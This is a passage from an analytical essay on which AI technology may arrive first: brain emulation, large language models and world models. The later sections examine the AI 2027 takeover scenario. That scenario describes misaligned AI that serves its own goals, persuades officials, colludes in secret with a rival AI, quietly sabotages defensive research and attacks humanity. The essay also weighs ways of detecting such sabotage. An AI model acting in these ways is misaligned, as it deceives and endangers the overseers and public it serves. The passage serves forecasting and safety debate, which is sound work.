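where *S*, *N* and *W* are the chances of a good outcome if ordinary AI, neuromorphic AI or whole brain emulation comes first.

The answer depends heavily on how well people would manage AI without help from emulations. For someone who puts the three chances at 30%, 20% and 54%, a push is worthwhile if emulation gets at least 29% of the shift. For someone who puts them at 80%, 70% and 76%, no push is worthwhile, because emulation is a worse starting point than ordinary AI. This matches Bostrom's conclusion that the emulation-first path is attractive only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's ability to manage AI's arrival.

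Bostrom adds that promoting emulation makes most sense if the two technologies would otherwise arrive at about the same time. Such similar timing looked more plausible in 2014 than it does now. If AI is likely to arrive decades before emulation, even a large effort to speed up emulation will rarely change which comes first.

### What the workshops concluded

In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) describes an informal poll at a 2009 workshop. The vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI.

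The 2011 workshop considered whether to speed up the technologies behind emulation. *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* quotes its report, in which attendees put the chance of success at roughly 14% if AI built from scratch came first. Despite that pessimism, their best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation. Timing was the most important tie-breaker, because faster work on emulation would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. One reader asked whether the same argument applies to speeding up ordinary AI, and another participant confirmed that it does.

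The two workshops' conclusions are compatible, because emulation could be the safest technology to have first and still be a bad one to fund. Neither conclusion is strong evidence. The first comes from an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a workshop on the subject, and the report of the second workshop describes many shortcomings in how it collected opinions.

### Eth's case for nanoscale neural probes

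Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that neuromorphic AI is the least safe of the three technologies but prefers emulation to AI built from scratch. He draws the relationship between safety and similarity to the brain as a J-shaped curve. Designs become less safe as they borrow more from the brain, because they get messier and harder to align with chosen values. Safety rises again only when a design is very close to a complete human brain, because it has human values of its own.

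Eth thinks mistakes with emulation would be easier to survive than mistakes with AI, because brains tolerate small disturbances and psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. The first emulation would also join a world with billions of minds at about its own level, while the first AI might be far more capable than anyone. He expects people to choose unusually ethical and intelligent candidates for uploading, who could then build AI more safely than ordinary humans. But he concedes that in an economy like the one in *The Age of Em*, employers would choose candidates for their profitability instead, and competition might tempt them to neglect safeguards.

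To make emulation arrive before neuromorphic AI, Eth proposes developing nanoscale neural probes that would record electrical and chemical activity inside a living brain. He considers them almost essential for emulation because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses. They would help neuromorphic AI less, because its developers need only general principles and can invent substitutes for whatever they don't understand.

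The probes would also help neuromorphic AI more than ordinary AI, which is a problem for the plan. Eth replies that emulation and neuromorphic AI share so much technology that they would probably arrive close together, so a modest boost is more likely to change their order than the order of neuromorphic and ordinary AI. Suppose the probes bring emulation forward by five years relative to neuromorphic AI, and neuromorphic AI forward by five years relative to ordinary AI. That would reverse a three-year lead of neuromorphic AI over emulation, but not a 15-year lead of ordinary AI over neuromorphic AI.

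The reply works only in futures where ordinary AI is late. If ordinary AI is 15 years ahead of neuromorphic AI, it still comes first, and the probes change only the order of the technologies behind it. The probes might also give neuromorphic developers detailed evidence of how living synapses change as an animal learns, which is what they most lack. Eth is right that recording from living brains is a serious bottleneck for emulation, but removing it might help emulation and neuromorphic AI about equally.

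### Whether emulation research does more harm than good

Some recent criticism of emulation research goes further than Bostrom's. According to this argument, the research starts helping AI developers with the first useful model of how a brain circuit learns, but almost all of the safety benefit comes much later, when a complete emulation has human values and judgement. AI companies have far more money and staff than emulation projects, so they would be quicker to exploit a discovery. And since emulation is extremely difficult, most projects will probably help AI development but stop before they produce a complete emulation.

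The obvious ways around this don't work very well. A secret project would have to employ many specialists for many years without leaks. Researchers could leave the brain's learning rules out of the model, but then it couldn't do a day's work. They could also use machine learning to fill in whatever they failed to measure. That would probably make the emulation more capable without making it more human, because it is easier to train a system to do a task well than to do it the way a person would.

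In the invented example, the critics would put emulation's share of the shift far below 43%. They seem right about research on how brains learn, but less convincing about mapping. A wiring diagram is essential for emulation, but an AI developer could copy fairly little from it without the learning rules. A funder could therefore support mapping and put off research on learning for as long as possible. The risk is also smaller if AI developers are already finding equally powerful methods on their own, because emulation research then adds little.

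The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, takes the opposite view and hopes that emulation will improve people's understanding of human nature in ways that help align AI. Knowing how brains produce human values could well help. But the knowledge would have to come early enough to influence how developers build AI, and the same studies could also make AI more capable.

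### How much neuroscience AI developers have used

If emulation research is likely to help AI, neuroscience should have helped it already. Bostrom lists many examples, including artificial neurons, which came from studies of brain anatomy, and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), which came from behaviourist psychology. The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 are large neural networks that developers commonly improve with reinforcement learning.

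These borrowings, however, are old and very general. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described their artificial neuron in 1943, and the behaviourists studied animals' behaviour rather than their neurons. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, came out of machine translation research in 2017. None of this work required the detailed brain maps or recordings that emulation projects produce.

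The record therefore supports only a weak coupling, in which broad ideas about brains influence AI, sometimes decades later. Researchers have hardly any good, detailed models of brain circuits yet, so there is little evidence about whether such models would speed up AI. The network that learned to add using a fly's wiring is not competitive with ordinary AI. But investors see commercial potential in the brain's methods. The company Flourish has reportedly raised about $500 million and is collecting brain data in the hope of finding the brain's core algorithm. So far, the clearest benefit has been from AI to brain research, where programs such as PATHFINDER have made brain maps much cheaper to check.

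Modern AI also weakens Bostrom's reason for ranking ordinary AI above neuromorphic AI. In his *Five ways* article, he preferred a mathematical approach because its developers would have to understand what they were building and might prove theorems about how it would behave. He disliked both neuromorphic AI and reliance on raw computing power because either could succeed without that understanding. Large language models are much closer to what he disliked, since developers train them with enormous amounts of computing power and can explain only part of how they work.

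If ordinary AI is therefore only slightly safer than neuromorphic AI, a push for emulation risks less. In the invented example, lowering the chance of a good outcome with ordinary AI from 50% to 42%, with the other numbers unchanged, cuts the share that emulation needs from 43% to 9%. But a push can only help if it changes which technology comes first, and it probably wouldn't, because AI is so far ahead.

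## Large language models and rival approaches to general AI

The AI that is so far ahead of brain emulation consists mostly of large language models. Developers train these models to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then use reinforcement learning to reward them for solving problems or finishing tasks. Several well-known researchers think this approach will stop improving before it reaches AGI and that a rival will overtake it. Their view is also a forecast about which technology comes first, but it is easier to check than one about emulation because the leading companies publish new results every few months.

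### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs. He thinks language models lack a *world model*, which he defines in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. A machine with a good world model can compare plans before acting. LeCun wants to train such models on video, sound and other noisy data, using a design called JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). Video contains much detail that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, so JEPA predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of individual pixels.

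In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), LeCun points out that no robot can match a ten-year-old at tasks the child has never practised, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in hours. But teenagers have already had more than a decade of practice at seeing and moving. LeCun thinks coding and mathematics suit language models because their sequences are predictable. So a language model that could run a robot in an unfamiliar home would be strong evidence against his view, much stronger than another mathematical proof.

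World models also have limits. Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) describes a preprint in which Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku consider a boat pushed off course by an unknown current and ask where the same current would have taken it if it had steered differently. They prove that a model trained only on what actually happened can't answer this by itself, however much data it has. Their remedy is to estimate the current from the observed outcome. In the simplest case, if the model predicts that the boat will end up 10 km north and it ends up 10 km north and 3 km east, the current must have pushed it 3 km east. The researchers can then add 3 km east to the prediction for any other heading. In four physics simulators, their method raised the share of variation that the predictions explained from 38–46% to 86–96%, with no retraining. This is an advance, but reviewers have not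 yet checked the work, and real currents are less regular than the one in this example. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that other preprints from LeCun's circle found current world models brittle.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus instead objects that neural networks are good at recognising patterns but unreliable at applying abstract rules, especially to cases unlike their training data. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he argued for hybrid or *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like those in algebra or a computer program. A network that reliably worked out and applied unfamiliar rules without a separate symbolic system would be evidence against his view.

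Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm like the one in the human brain, which would be a form of neuromorphic AI. He thinks language models get most of their ability by imitating what people have already written. Humans invented language, science and industry with no earlier civilisation to imitate, and he doubts that language models could do the same. People also keep learning on the job for years, while a language model's internal connections normally stay fixed after training. It would count against his view if a language model became an expert in a new field through months of its own experience, without people to teach it.

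Byrnes also expects the missing algorithm to be fairly simple, so a small group might go from unimpressive results to AGI very quickly. If he is right, comparing rates of progress is almost useless, because his preferred approach would show little progress until shortly before it produced AGI. This also makes his forecast hard to test, since we would expect years without visible progress on brain-like algorithms whether the idea is right or wrong.

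### What experts expected

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 which approaches "might contribute the most" to machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They invited 549 people, of whom 170 replied. This is the survey in which none of the most-cited AI authors chose brain emulation. Across all four groups, the shares were:

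| Approach | Share | Approach | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Another method that at least one researcher knows | 23.7% |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
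| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% | Robotics | 4.1% |
| A method nobody knows yet | 32.5% | Bayesian nets | 2.6% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | | |

The shares add up to about 474%, so the average respondent chose about 4.7 items. Most were keeping several possibilities open. Today's leading systems depend on neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, and between 35% and 40% of respondents chose each of these. Cognitive science was the most popular choice but has contributed much less directly. The list didn't include language modelling or reinforcement learning, so respondents could have chosen the combination that now leads only under "another method".

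The survey is a weak test of respondents' foresight. Müller and Bostrom included the question about approaches mainly to get people thinking before they gave dates, and considered the exact options unimportant. They found no relevant link between the approaches people chose and the dates they expected. Someone who chose "artificial neural networks" may not have been predicting that neural networks would be enough.

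Experts were more sceptical about scaling in a later survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing* attributes this answer to 475 researchers. But according to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part in the survey as a whole, and they could choose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body, so the 76% figure is probably based on fewer than 475 people. About a fifth of the participants were students, and 67% worked mainly in universities, where few people can train the largest models.

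Marcus would find support in the same survey. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least 50% symbolic techniques. This figure is hard to interpret because there is no standard way to measure how much of a system is symbolic. A language model that writes and runs a program could get almost any percentage, depending on whether the measure is lines of code, computing time or the number of decisions each part makes.

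The heads of AI companies were much more optimistic. Fortune (2025) contrasts the survey with a statement by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AGI could come as early as 2026. Company heads need investors to believe in their approach, and so does LeCun now, so neither side's confidence is strong evidence without results.

At Davos in January 2025, Yann LeCun said he expected a new kind of AI to overtake current systems within three to five years, according to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). Vulcan Post quotes him as saying that within five years nobody sensible would use language models, "at least not as the central component of an AI system". About a third of the five years has passed, and language models are still the central component of the leading systems, but his forecast runs until January 2030.

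### How GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games, is a useful test of these disagreements because the games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, infer the rules and the goal, and plan. Its designers at ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to see how many actions people needed. The scoring compares the number of actions an AI system takes with the number people took, so a system that solves a game by trying everything scores low.

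A model plays through a *harness*, software that sends it each new position, carries out its moves and determines how much of its earlier work it can still see. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaces the older part of a long session with a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

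| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort. Memory can therefore matter more than extra thinking. TNW also corrects a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two used different harnesses. On the Standard harness, the score still rose sharply, from 7.8% to 62.7%, so better memory can't explain all of the progress.

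OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that retaining reasoning and using compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. They argue that OpenAI trains its models with these features and gives them to customers, so a test without them underestimates what the models can do. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support it. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapter better shows what OpenAI's customers can use.

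The results count against LeCun's broader claim that almost no current systems can predict the consequences of their actions. Astra developed a compact notation for objects, positions, rules and plans, which ARC Prize describes as a symbolic world model. In the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This is good evidence that a system can learn to model an unfamiliar world without anyone training a separate world model first.

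But the games leave out most of what LeCun considers difficult. They are deterministic, and the model receives each position as text, whereas a robot in a kitchen has to interpret camera images and deal with actions that don't always have the same effect. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it considers the games much simpler than the open-ended real world.

The strongest form of Marcus's claim has also become harder to defend. ARC Prize describes the adapter as improving the model's memory without supplying rules or a place to run programs, and Astra still worked out and applied the rules of nearly every game. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to progress in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. The games have fixed rules, though, so Marcus could still be right that such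 systems will be too unreliable in messier settings. The evidence bears less on Byrnes's claim, because learning each game within a session doesn't show that Astra could build up expertise over months.

Sceptics have misjudged the pace of progress before. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil said he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about AI companies' revenue. He still expected slow progress on agency, the ability to pursue a goal and adapt when a plan fails. He cited Anthropic's model Claude, which took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in *Pokémon*. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. The setups differed, so the two results don't measure a rate of improvement, but a task that had looked like good evidence for slow progress was no longer hard.

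### When a language model with tools is still a language model

Someone who forecasts that language models will reach AGI first has to decide how much developers can add to a language model before it counts as a different approach. It makes sense to count the result as the same approach if the companies, chips and training methods that improve language models also produce the added abilities.

Astra's better memory easily passes this test. The adapter stores reasoning that the model produced, and OpenAI trains its models to use such reasoning. The improvement from 62.7% to 99.9% required no progress on a rival approach.

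Code is a harder case. In another harness, PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict where patrols would move. A programming language follows explicit rules, so Marcus can reasonably call the combination neurosymbolic. In 2025 he described earlier models that wrote and ran code as an accidental vindication of neurosymbolic AI. He has a point about what the finished systems contain, but programming languages are decades old, and the new element is the language model's ability to use them. A comparison of rates of progress should therefore give the language model most of the credit.

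A language model that had to consult a separately trained world model before it could act safely in a house would be a different case. Progress would then depend on research like LeCun's, even if the robot still used a language model to talk. A network whose internal connections kept changing as it worked would also be a substantial departure, closer to what Byrnes expects. Some future systems will probably combine these approaches so thoroughly that no label fits well.

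Forecasters who agree about AI can still report different probabilities if they define "language model" differently. Suppose two people agree that a language model has a 20% chance of reaching AGI first without tools, and a 50% chance if memory, code and other tools are allowed. One will report 20% and the other 50% if only the second counts systems with these tools as language models. Asking each of them whether Astra in PRO-LONG counts as a language model would reveal this difference.

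### How investment affects the race

Language models have improved faster than their rivals, but they have also received far more money. Good results attract investment, which pays for the chips and researchers needed to produce more good results. Students learn the methods that companies are hiring for, and engineers write software for the methods that most people use. This resembles the lock-in that Arthur described, except that investment has the role that adoption has in his model.

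Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, up 77% on the previous year, Tom's Hardware (2026) reported after their first-quarter results. AMI Labs, one of the best-funded companies pursuing an alternative to language models, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the four companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud computing, and AMI can spread its money over several years. But even if only a seventh of the $725 billion went to language models, that would be about 100 times what AMI has raised.

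A simple model shows how much such a gap could matter. Let *F* be the ratio of funding between language models and a rival, and *R* the ratio of their observed rates of progress. Let *q* be what the ratio of rates would have been with equal funding. If progress grows with funding to the power α, then

*R* = *q* × *F*^α, so *q* = *R*/*F*^α.

Suppose language models have 100 times the funding and improve ten times as fast. These numbers are invented, and there is no common scale for measuring *R*.

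| How progress responds to funding | α | *q* | With equal funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 1 | 0.1 | The rival improves ten times as fast |
| As the square root | 1/2 | 1 | Both improve equally fast |
| As the fourth root | 1/4 | 3.2 | Language models improve about three times as fast |

The same lead is compatible with the rival being much better, equally good or worse. Under the square-root rule, which Hanson also used, the tenfold lead is no evidence of which approach is more promising. To compare the approaches, a forecaster would need to know how strongly money affects progress in each field, which is very hard to estimate.

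The model probably overstates the rivals' prospects because it treats funding as random, when investors chose language models largely because earlier, cheaper ones had worked. Neural networks also made their breakthrough without a huge budget. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues won a major image-recognition contest with a network trained on two gaming graphics cards. Symbolic AI, by contrast, had been the dominant approach for decades. This history is evidence for neural networks from a time when they had no funding advantage, but we can infer little from it about LeCun's world models, which are also neural networks.

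Luck with hardware may have mattered as well. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it isn't better than the alternatives. Researchers had most of the basic methods for deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but these ran badly on ordinary processors. The networks became practical when researchers started using graphics chips developed for video games. Chipmakers then designed new chips for neural networks, which made it even harder for very different ideas to compete.

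Hooker's argument explains why a good idea might look bad for decades, but not which neglected ideas are good. Most ideas that run badly on current chips would probably fail on other chips too. The argument also fits some rivals better than others. LeCun's JEPA trains on the same kind of chips as a language model, so the hardware can't have held it back much. Rule-based programs run well on ordinary processors, which are cheap and plentiful. The argument fits brain emulation better, because graphics chips run large brain models inefficiently.

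Spending on language models also helps their competitors, because world-model researchers can use the same chips, software and AI coding assistants. Some researchers are also moving from language models to rival approaches. Associated Press' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, who had studied language models for more than seven years when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end. But LeCun warned in a New York Times interview, summarised by NYU (2026), that the industry's focus on language models could stall work on other approaches.

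Lack of money is becoming a weaker explanation for why LeCun's approach in particular lags behind language models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, the year before OpenAI released GPT-3, the model that convinced many people that scaling worked. AMI has now raised about the same amount, without allowing for inflation, and can buy much better chips. If AMI produces nothing comparable to GPT-3 within a few years, its supporters will find it harder to blame funding. Even then, world models might need more money than language models did to produce comparable results.

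Whether investment explains the lead matters most to funders. A philanthropist who wants to know whether another billion dollars would change which technology comes first needs an estimate of *q*. A forecaster who expects language models to keep most of the money can predict that they will keep improving quickly without knowing whether the investment was justified. That forecast becomes much less reliable if investors lose confidence, because the chips and researchers could move to a rival approach within a few years.

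## AI 2027 and the progress of defensive technology

If language models keep improving quickly, they will speed up work on other technologies, including weapons and the defences against them. In one ending of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that in this ending offensive technology makes extraordinary progress for years while defensive technology hardly improves.

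### From automated research to takeover

The scenario follows OpenBrain, an invented American company whose rivals start three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to do AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speedup with a *progress multiplier*, the number of weeks of ordinary algorithmic progress the company makes in one week. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 10 by June 2027 and about 50 by September 2027. OpenBrain has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, has stolen one of OpenBrain's earlier models and is then about three months behind.

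OpenBrain's best AI has goals that its developers didn't intend. Some developers notice warning signs, but a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the system, which then designs a successor to serve its own goals instead of the company's. Hacking matters early in the story. Thousands of copies of a 2027 model can find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond, so the American government starts to treat AI as a military asset. Persuasion matters more later, when officials come to rely on the successor's excellent advice and it lobbies them much as a company would.

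By 2028 the successor runs weapons programmes and robot factories. In 2029 it makes a secret deal with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, and a joint system called Consensus-1 replaces them both. Consensus-1 attacks with biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. In the scenario's other ending, OpenBrain slows down in time and people stay in control.

### Buterin's objection

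Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, expects AI to advance more slowly than this but accepts the fast timeline for the sake of argument. His objection has four steps:

1. By 2029 in the scenario, medicine can cure cancer and ageing, and people can upload their minds. By 2030, robots are covering open land with factories.
2. Progress that general would help defenders too. If the strongest AI can fill the fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.
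3. Yet the people whom Consensus-1 attacks seem to have roughly the economic and defensive abilities of today.
4. The ending therefore lets the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's stay about where they were, which is incompatible with the general progress in step 1.

Buterin thinks defenders wouldn't have to win outright, because a high chance of even partial failure could deter an already powerful AI from attacking.

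Buterin is most specific about disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission fourfold, quickly telling people they are infected might cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, and Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20. An epidemic grows only if each case causes more than one new case on average. Epidemiologists usually put the average for measles at 12 to 18 in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would bring it down to between 0.7 and 1, which supports his claim that even measles would stop spreading. A tenfold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles could still spread.

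These figures assume that everybody has the protection. If it covers only a share *c* of transmission, the number of new cases per case is

*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *c* + *c*/18),

where *R*₀ is the number without any protection.

| Share of transmission covered | About as contagious as early Covid (*R*₀ = 3) | About as contagious as measles (*R*₀ = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 0.7 | 3.7 |
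| One third | 2.1 | 10.3 |

With 80% coverage, the measures stop the milder disease but not the more contagious one. Buterin also wants sensors that detect unfamiliar viruses in the environment, which would make it much harder for a weapon to spread unnoticed. He admits his biological defences don't cover some threats in the scenario, such as insect-sized drones, but he thinks these would kill less suddenly and that it is clearer how to defend against them.

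Biological defence would be useless if the leading AI could switch it off, so Buterin adds three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not have persuaded people that they don't need defences.

Buterin argues that defenders will eventually have the advantage over hackers. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would do great damage, but once such tools are widely available, developers can run them before releasing their software. Some flaws will remain because people can't say exactly what they want a program to do, or don't bother to secure unimportant programs, but Buterin expects neither problem to affect the systems that keep people alive. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from an AI-generated survey, that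 assumes developers use the best security techniques. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts.

He also argues that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code, superintelligence would be less powerful than AI 2027 suggests. But in the scenario those copies belong to the attacker, so they might not write secure code for anyone else even if they could.

Buterin proposes countering persuasion by giving people AI assistants that are loyal to them and run on their own devices. Even an assistant slightly less capable than the persuader could point out manipulation. Equipping everyone would take too long, so he would start with politicians, civil servants and key company staff. This might help against lies and tricks, but much of what OpenBrain's AI tells officials is good advice. The assistant would have to work out that that AI's long-term aims were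 bad, which OpenBrain's own safety team couldn't prove.

### Who would build the defences?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, responds to the essay passage by passage and agrees with much of it. He accepts that slower AI progress would leave more time for defence and that relying on a single dominant AI is dangerous. He also suspects a real takeover would be messier than the scenario's. But he doesn't see a contradiction. He imagines the leading companies absorbing, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028, so that nearly all the new technology comes from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs. The second-strongest AI would then be on the attacker's side.

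This answers the charge of inconsistency, but only by adding an event that AI 2027 leaves out of its race ending. The American projects merge in the slowdown ending, and Kokotajlo says he would expect them to merge in the race ending too. Buterin seems to have found a missing premise rather than a contradiction, and much of the story depends on that premise.

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gives the strongest version of the reply in the discussion below Kokotajlo's post. All the best AIs in the scenario belong to one coalition, so they would design the filters, vaccines and secure software. If a defence threatened their plans, they could produce a bad version or not invent it at all.

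Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks people might notice if the AI sabotaged defensive work. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up a separate list. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts found, the company could treat that as evidence of sabotage and train against it. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could visibly pursue plenty of worthwhile projects and neglect only those that would stop it. People would disagree about whether the neglect was sinister, just as they disagree about companies' priorities now. Davidson's test seems worth running, but it works only if OpenBrain's leaders are suspicious enough to act on an ambiguous result, and in the scenario they already trust the system.

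The same difficulty applies to loyal assistants. Nobody in this ending learns how to make a superintelligent AI loyal to anyone, so politicians have no trustworthy assistant to put on their devices. Good defences at home also wouldn't be enough against an army. Kokotajlo points out that an unhackable French power grid wouldn't protect France from the combined robot forces of America and China. This also weakens Buterin's argument from deterrence, because a partly failed attack harms the attacker only if the survivors can hit back.

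### The length of the lead and the number of developers

Kokotajlo thinks six months is probably too long a lead for a trustworthy AI to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was improving fastest. But at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects alignment work to set a company back by more than three months.

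How far ahead a lead of a few months puts an AI depends on how fast capabilities grow. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Buterin explains that if all AIs grow exponentially, the ratio of their capabilities stays the same, whereas faster-than-exponential growth widens the leader's advantage. Suppose a rival goes through the same stages as the leader three months later. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19 times as capable as the rival. If it doubles every month, the leader is 2³ = 8 times as capable.

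A six-month lead would matter most in hacking and persuasion, where an AI can act within minutes. Davidson thinks it would matter much less for physical defences, since both a takeover and a large building programme would take years.

Having more developers also does little to raise the chance that at least one AI is aligned, unless their systems can fail independently. Suppose each of five leading companies has a 70% chance of building a misaligned AI. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. But Demski expects even hundreds of companies to use similar methods and data. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a shared flaw that makes every system misaligned, and that without it each system has a 25% chance of being misaligned. Each company's risk is still 70%, but the chance that all five are misaligned rises to about 60%.

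Several misaligned AIs might also cooperate against people. Davidson replies that people could offer one of them a deal to report the others, using laws and courts to make the offer credible. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, supports trying this but doubts that people would offer enough. People would also struggle to tell which AI was telling the truth once the AIs were far more capable than they were.

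### When a defence comes too late

An invention protects nobody until people have made and installed it. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, and vaccinating most adults took many more months.

AI 2027 puts superintelligence in December 2027 and the attack in mid-2030, taken here as July. In a hypothetical case using these dates, a trustworthy developer reaches superintelligence six months after the misaligned AI and designs an excellent system of filters and virus detectors a month later. Approval takes six months, building the factories takes a year, and installation takes 18 months.

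| Stage completed | Six-month lag | No lag | Six-month lag, rollout twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy superintelligence | June 2028 | December 2027 | June 2028 |
| Design | July 2028 | January 2028 | July 2028 |
| Approval | January 2029 | July 2028 | October 2028 |
| Factories | January 2030 | July 2029 | April 2029 |
| Installation | July 2031 | January 2031 | January 2030 |
| Compared with the attack | 12 months late | 6 months late | 6 months early |

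In the first case, the defenders have their design two years before the attack but finish installing it a year after. If installation proceeds steadily, only about a third of the system is in place in July 2030. By the earlier formula, that wouldn't stop even a disease about as contagious as early Covid. Halving the rollout time solves the problem, but closing the gap between the developers doesn't.

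AI 2027 already includes a delay of this kind. New medicines appear every week in 2028 but still move very slowly through the American drug regulator. The robot factories grow much faster because both governments waive ordinary rules in special economic zones. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore have a reason to expect military and industrial technology to spread faster than medicine. Buterin can fairly ask why governments would waive the rules for factories but not for air filters, especially if they feared a biological attack.

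Consensus-1 waits until 2030 because waiting makes its attack more likely to succeed, so it might attack sooner if it saw that a defence was nearly complete. Starting work on defences before such an AI exists would be safer. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps can be designed without superintelligence, and a government that began the same 36-month rollout in January 2027 would finish in January 2030.

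### Would AI speed up every technology?

Buterin and Kokotajlo both assume that superintelligent AI would bring astonishing technologies within a few years. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions this. Epoch finds it quite plausible that automating AI research would make AI much better very quickly, but says people rarely examine whether a huge supply of excellent researchers would then be enough to produce, say, molecular nanotechnology in a year or two.

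AI 2027 itself includes one bottleneck. When OpenBrain's algorithms improve ten times as fast as usual, its AI as a whole improves only about five times as fast, because the supply of chips grows at its normal rate. Other technologies have more bottlenecks. If AI does a share *s* of a project's work *k* times as fast as people, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

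times as fast. Take two invented projects that would each have lasted ten years, and let *k* be 50. A software project in which AI can speed up 90% of the work takes about 14 months. A medical project in which it can speed up only 30%, because the rest is trials and manufacturing, still takes about seven years. The same AI has produced a large difference in rates between two technologies that used to advance together.

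This may favour attackers, who don't have to show that what they make is safe or persuade the public to accept it. But attackers need laboratories and factories too, and robots could shorten the slow part of both attackers' and defenders' projects. In AI 2027, factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028.

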